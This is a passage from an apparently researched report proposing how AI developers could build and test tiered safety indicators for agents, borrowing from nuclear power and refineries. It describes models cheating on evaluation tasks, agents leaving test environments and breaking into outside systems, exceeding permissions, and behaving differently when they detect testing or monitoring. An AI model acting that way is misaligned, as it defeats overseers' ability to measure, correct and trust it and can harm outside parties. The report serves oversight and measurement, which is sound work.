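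The conversion could also be too optimistic because it leaves out other kinds of task that lead to the same behaviour, and people who deliberately try to defeat the safeguards. The model might also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Evaluators cannot correct for this just by repeating the same test.

However, the 8 per cent figure may better reflect the danger inside AI companies. The OpenAI and Anthropic cases both arose during testing, when developers often weaken safeguards to see what a model can do. When a safety manager decides whether to connect such a test to the internet, a rate measured with safeguards off is more relevant than one from ordinary use.

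### One model, three results

Even when the number of runs is known, the result depends on how the evaluator scores them. METR summarises a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR obtained 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated.

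A model cheats when it gets credit for a task without doing it as intended, for example by finding the expected answer. An evaluator might count such a run as a failure, exclude it, or count it as a success. This choice can greatly change the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it is as likely to succeed as to fail. As an invented example, suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It completes 40 honestly, fails 30 and cheats on 30. Suppose also that, under any scoring rule, its odds of success fall by a quarter each time the task length doubles.

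| Treatment of cheating | Successes to failures at 16 hours | Odds | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 40 to 60 | 0.67 | 6 hours |
| Left out | 40 to 30 | 1.33 | 32 hours |
| Success | 70 to 30 | 2.33 | 123 hours |

In the middle row, the odds of success at 16 hours are 1.33. Doubling the task length cuts the odds by a quarter, to 1, so the horizon is 32 hours. Because the odds fall slowly as tasks get longer, a moderate change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot.

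The right rule for scoring cheating depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how much work the model can do honestly should count cheating as failure, while someone worried about what it could achieve by any means might count at least some cheating as success. But if a table used one rule for last year's model and another for this year's, the change in scoring alone could produce a large rise or fall. API's change of definitions in 2016 raised the same problem on a much smaller scale.

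The time horizon measures what a model can do, not how safely it behaves, so a longer horizon is not in itself a safety failure. Runs in which the model cheats complicate that measurement, but they are more directly relevant to safety because the model has departed from what its evaluators intended, much as agents do when they leave a test environment. Publishing the share of runs with cheating alongside the horizon preserves this information as a second indicator from the same test, with almost no extra work.

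## How an AI indicator scheme could be built and tested

The incident reports and test results available in 2026 do not form a system like the NRC's or API's. To build one, somebody would have to define the events, choose denominators and thresholds, and decide who reports what. Several proposals cover some of these steps, and most borrow from nuclear power, aviation or automated driving.

### A risk indicator paired with a control indicator

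One approach starts from a risk tolerance, the highest level of risk that society will accept, and translates it into indicators a developer can measure. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, propose two kinds. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the level of risk, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a proxy for the strength of the protection, such as how hard it is to steal the model. When a risk indicator crosses its threshold, the matching control indicator must meet its own threshold. If it doesn't, the developer must pause development until it does.

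Suppose, using invented figures, that the tolerated chance of a major cyberattack is 1 per cent a year, and that a model with a certain hacking score would carry a 20 per cent chance without safeguards. The safeguards must then cut the chance by 95 per cent. If a more capable model raised the chance without safeguards to 40 per cent, they would have to cut it by 97.5 per cent.

The NRC derived some of its thresholds in a similar way, but it had risk models of real plants. Campos and colleagues would rely on structured surveys of experts. They might ask experts, for example, which hacking task a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malicious software into a large American company by ten percentage points. They concede that quantifying the link between capabilities and risks is still hard.

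A hacking score also differs from most indicators in the older industries. Like the amount of flammable liquid in a tank, it shows how much harm a failure could do but not whether failures are becoming more common. Control indicators are closer to what refineries and reactors count. One example from Campos and colleagues is the monthly number of jailbreaks, which are requests that get round a model's safeguards. A bare count would rise with the number of users and leave out any jailbreaks that nobody noticed.

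Beyond the original proposal, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also expects developers to use both kinds of indicator in their published safety policies.

### Indicators tied to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. UL 4600, a safety standard for automated vehicles and other autonomous products, attaches indicators to the claims in that argument. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold, and that crossing the threshold means the claim is false.

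One claim might be that an AI agent cannot reach the internet from its test environment. The indicator would be the number of outside connections, with a threshold of zero. A single connection would disprove the claim, but a count of zero would not prove it, because the agent might have found an unmonitored route. The green indicators at Davis-Besse had the same limitation.

The advantage of this method is that every indicator has a stated purpose. Ortega applies it to incident reporting. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", which might claim that the model cannot help someone without security expertise to find and exploit software flaws. If the developer discovered an event that weakened a claim, it would have 24 hours to tell a government agency. The agency could then require every relevant developer to fix the weakness, which would protect other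 companies' customers too.

However, Ortega's proposal covers only publicly released models. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a developer's own test, so the scheme would probably not cover it.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) finds a similar gap in most safety cases for frontier AI. The argument is usually that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing dangerous. Aircraft engineers base their safety argument on decisions made throughout the design as well as on tests, and they keep it up to date until the aircraft is retired. If an AI safety case begins at release, its indicators will miss whatever goes wrong in training and testing.

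### Who should collect the figures

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws four lessons from voluntary safety programmes in aviation and four from those in nuclear power, where INPO and WANO are the obvious models. It argues that similar programmes could use AI developers' expertise and resources to reduce risk.

AI developers already have a consortium that could run an indicator scheme. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes an agreement that the Forum's members signed in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to steal models, and dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the pilot. The Forum reports that this sharing has led to concrete safety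 improvements, but outsiders cannot check the claim. The agreement covers exchanging warnings, which is different from counting events by a common rule.

The Frontier Model Forum thinks voluntary sharing generally suits precursors and near misses better than compulsory reporting. It worries that a broad legal duty to report would bury serious incidents under trivial ones and make companies share less. By contrast, when *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades governments, it checks whether their reporting systems explicitly cover near misses or precursors, and whether officials have published records of specific incidents.

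Developers would address both concerns if they reported serious events to a regulator and counts of less serious ones to an industry body, using common definitions for both. API's lower two tiers have no common definitions.

An industry body should not set the tolerance, though. Özcan, in *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, summarises a comparison of AI with nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. In those industries, governments commonly define the acceptable risk and inspectors check compliance. AI companies mostly chose their own thresholds, which were loosely defined and did not always lead to a specific response. Reporting laws have since added some outside oversight, but they do not define an acceptable level of risk. The different types of threshold also have no universally accepted definitions, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

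### What assurance researchers doubt

Bloomfield and Rushby, who have experience with aircraft and other systems whose failure can kill, think AI developers define "the system" too narrowly (*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, 2024). A model's safety depends on the people who use it, the software around it and the way updates reach customers, so an indicator that covers only the model will miss many failures.

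Bloomfield and Rushby also see a gap between what evaluators measure and what they conclude. An evaluator may find that experts failed to make a model misbehave in a week of trying. Concluding that the model will behave well in a year of ordinary use requires a theory that connects the two, and the two researchers think the field lacks one. They say current methods give "very low confidence".

Their third doubt concerns scale. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of aircraft systems to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate from experience alone would take three billion hours without a failure. A million copies of an AI agent could accumulate those hours in about four months, far faster than any aircraft fleet could. But the copies share flaws, so their hours are not independent evidence, and the developer may have replaced the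 model by then.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest relying less on understanding the model and more on guards, which are simpler safeguards that check the model's behavior from outside. Operators can tell whether a reactor core is within safe limits from a few measurements of flow, temperature and pressure. A network filter around an agent works on the same principle, and a developer can count each attempt it blocks as an event.

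However, guards cover only what their designers thought of. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, modern aircraft have had no accidents caused by a system failing to meet its specification. The accidents came from specifications that omitted a hazard, as with the 737 MAX. An AI scheme therefore also needs a place to record strange events that fit none of its definitions.

### An illustration: four tiers for AI agents

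The table below adapts the tiers of API RP 754 to AI agents. It is an illustration, and no developer or regulator uses it.

| Tier | Event test | Denominator | Who reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Harm outside the developer | An unauthorised action injures someone, or enters, changes or disrupts an outsider's private system or data | Millions of agent actions | The developer or the victim, to a regulator |
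| 2. Contained unauthorised action | An unauthorised action takes effect but meets no Tier 1 test | Millions of agent actions | The developer, to an industry body |
| 3. Demand on a safeguard | A filter, monitor or person stops an unauthorised action before it takes effect | Millions of agent actions | The developer, from automatic logs, to the industry body |
| 4. Overdue safety work | A safeguard test, alert review or promised repair is past its due date | Items due that month | The developer's safety staff, to the industry body |

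An action is one command or request that an agent sends to a tool. It is unauthorised if it falls outside written permissions that the developer or customer set before the run began. Everything that happens in one run counts as one event, and runs whose agents worked together count as a single event. An event belongs to the highest tier it reaches. The report also gives the number of agents and attempts as a measure of severity, so an attack by 700 cooperating agents would be one very severe Tier 1 event.

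Victims can report Tier 1 events because they may be the first to notice them, as Hugging Face was. Ortega similarly suggests that users and companies that build on a model may need a way to report incidents.

An invented event shows how the tests work. A developer asks an agent to repair some software and gives it access to one folder. The agent finds a password there and uses it to open the developer's payroll database. Staff notice 40 minutes later. The agent acted outside its permissions and the action took effect, so the event is at least Tier 2. It stays at Tier 2 if the payroll records are the developer's own and nobody outside was affected. It would have been Tier 1 if the database had belonged to a customer, and Tier 3 if the database had rejected the password.

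In the second event, an agent in a hacking test tries 300 times in ten minutes to connect to an outside website, and a network filter blocks every attempt. This is one Tier 3 event with 300 attempts. Staff then find that the filter's monthly test is three weeks overdue, which adds one item to Tier 4. The event would have been Tier 2 if one connection had succeeded and the agent had only read a public page, and Tier 1 if the agent had broken into the website's private files.

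Suppose the developer reports these figures for two quarters, with no Tier 1 events:

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Agent actions | 10 million | 30 million |
| Tier 2 events | 2 | 9 |
| Tier 3 events | 400 | 900 |
| Tiers 2 and 3 per million actions | 40 | 30 |
| Share of these events that took effect | 0.5% | 1.0% |

The raw counts more than doubled, but the agents exceeded their permissions less often relative to the amount of work they did. The last row suggests that the safeguards may have become worse at stopping them. These two rates work like the paired indicators of Campos and colleagues, one for the danger and one for the protection. The evidence that the safeguards got worse is weak, because even if they were equally good in both quarters, at least nine of the 11 Tier 2 events would fall in the second quarter about 30 per cent of the time.

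Setting thresholds would require about a year of data, except for Tier 1, where any event could stop similar runs until an outside reviewer had accepted the repair.

### Objections to borrowing from older industries

**No accepted model links AI precursors to catastrophe.** The NRC can estimate how likely a failed generator was to lead to core damage, but nobody can make a convincing estimate of how likely an agent that opens a payroll database is to cause a catastrophe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds a lack of stable scientific consensus in the field and attributes it to the pace of change. Part of the path is already known, however. Agents have left test environments and broken into other organisations' computers, so Tier 2 and Tier 1 events of this kind lie on one causal path, and data could show how often a Tier 2 event leads to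 a Tier 1 event. The same reasoning does not apply to a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic. The scheme could give evidence about intrusions by agents, but a low count of events would be almost no evidence about the risk from biological weapons.

**Last year's rates may describe a model that no longer runs.** UL 4600 requires companies to link indicator data to the version that produced it, and AI developers could do the same. They could also run the old and new models on the same tasks for a while. Developers can establish a new model's rate fastest for frequent events. At 900 Tier 3 events a quarter, the invented developer would collect 36 in under four days, whereas 36 Tier 2 events would take a year at nine a quarter. Tier 4 depends less on the model, because the same staff may fall behind on reviews whichever model they oversee.

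**There are too few developers to compare.** With six companies, a correlation between an indicator and later incidents would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. Researchers could instead compare the many products and test environments within each company. These share models and managers, so, like reactors at one site, they would not be fully independent. A developer can also run experiments that would be unthinkable at a refinery, which is probably AI's biggest advantage over the older industries. For example, it could apply a stricter filter to a random half of its runs and see whether Tier 2 events were rarer in that half.

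**A model, unlike a valve, may detect a test and behave differently.** Counting events in real work avoids part of this problem. Evaluators can also copy tasks from real work into a test and compare how often the events occur in each. If a model exceeds its permissions in 1 per cent of the real runs and 0.1 per cent of the copies, the tests are misleading. The method fails if the model behaves well whenever it expects anyone to read the logs, since real work is also monitored. No indicator based on observed behaviour can fully solve this problem, which gets worse as models get better at recognising when people are watching.

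**People who misuse AI adapt to safeguards.** A fall in blocked requests for help with hacking might mean that fewer criminals are trying, or that they have found a way round the filter. Publishing the figure could also show them which safeguard is weakest. Ziosi and colleagues add that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Misuse is best measured separately from the four tiers, which are better suited to agents that exceed their permissions without being asked to. A developer could regularly hire new experts to attack its safeguards and record how long they take to succeed, which would keep the test up to date as attackers improve. As Campos and colleagues recommend, it could also track outside signs such as criminals' growing use of AI.

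### A plan for testing the scheme

The older industries adopted most of their indicators before anyone had shown that the indicators predicted accidents, and then found them hard to test. AI developers could build tests into their indicator schemes from the start.

**The industry body would record its predictions in advance.** At the start of each quarter, it would use Tiers 3 and 4 to list the products most likely to have a Tier 2 event, and deposit the list with the regulator. This would prevent researchers from trying hundreds of correlations and reporting the best, as happened in the EPRI study. Suppose there are 40 products, the list names ten, and eight products have a Tier 2 event, including five on the list. A random list would include two of the eight on average, and five or more only about 1.5 per cent of the time, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. But a list of the ten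 products with the worst Tier 2 record last quarter might have included four, in which case the lower tiers would have added only one. The plan must therefore always include this second comparison, which neither the mining study nor the nuclear culture survey made.

**Planted faults would measure detection.** A separate team would secretly stage unauthorised actions and count how many the monitors catch. The catch rate would help show whether a change in reported events comes from agents' behaviour or from detection. Suppose monitors catch half of the staged actions in one quarter and 80 per cent in the next, while the number of real Tier 2 events they find rises from nine to 14. The estimated true numbers are 18 and 17.5, so detection improved and behaviour hardly changed. The estimate is too low if staged actions are easier to spot than real ones, so the team should copy methods that agents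 have used. Even so, planted faults would give developers a direct measure of how much goes unreported, which airlines and mines have lacked.

**Inspections would be independent of self-reports.** Outside auditors would choose a sample of raw logs, classify the events without seeing the developer's classification, and compare the two. The Idaho laboratory did this for nuclear plants when it recounted functional failures. A random sample would be inefficient. The invented developer had one Tier 2 event per 3.3 million actions in its second quarter, so an auditor who read a million actions would probably find none. Most of the sample should come from runs that set off an alert, with some random runs to catch what the alerts missed.

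**Lower tiers can be tested against later events in higher tiers.** Researchers could rank products by overdue safety work, divide them into two halves with equal activity, and count Tier 2 events in the next quarter. If the worse half had twice the event rate, they would need about 54 events for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The hypothetical developer would take 18 months to record that many, but six developers of the same size could do it in one quarter by pooling their data, which is a strong practical reason for common definitions.

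Managers will spoil this test if they simply clear the backlog, as in the EPRI study. To preserve the evidence, staff could choose at random which products to review first when they have more overdue reviews of similar urgency than they can finish at once. If the products that wait have more Tier 2 events, the delays probably contribute to those events.

Tier 1 events will hopefully be too rare for such comparisons. For these events, Ratiu and colleagues suggest indicators that monitor the other indicators. One flags any loss that occurred without a warning from a lower level. Another flags when a product crosses a threshold again before staff have finished analysing the previous crossing, a sign that they cannot keep up. The first should always appear beside the number of false alarms.

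**Indicators should be retired by a rule written beforehand.** For example, the industry body could drop an indicator that fails for four quarters in a row to improve on predictions from past events alone, unless tests with planted faults show that it detects a serious problem that has not occurred. When the body replaces an indicator, it should keep recording the old one alongside the new one for a year. Developers should not make the final decision, because they benefit when an indicator that makes them look bad is dropped. The regulator or an independent panel could make it, using the predictions deposited at the start of each quarter.
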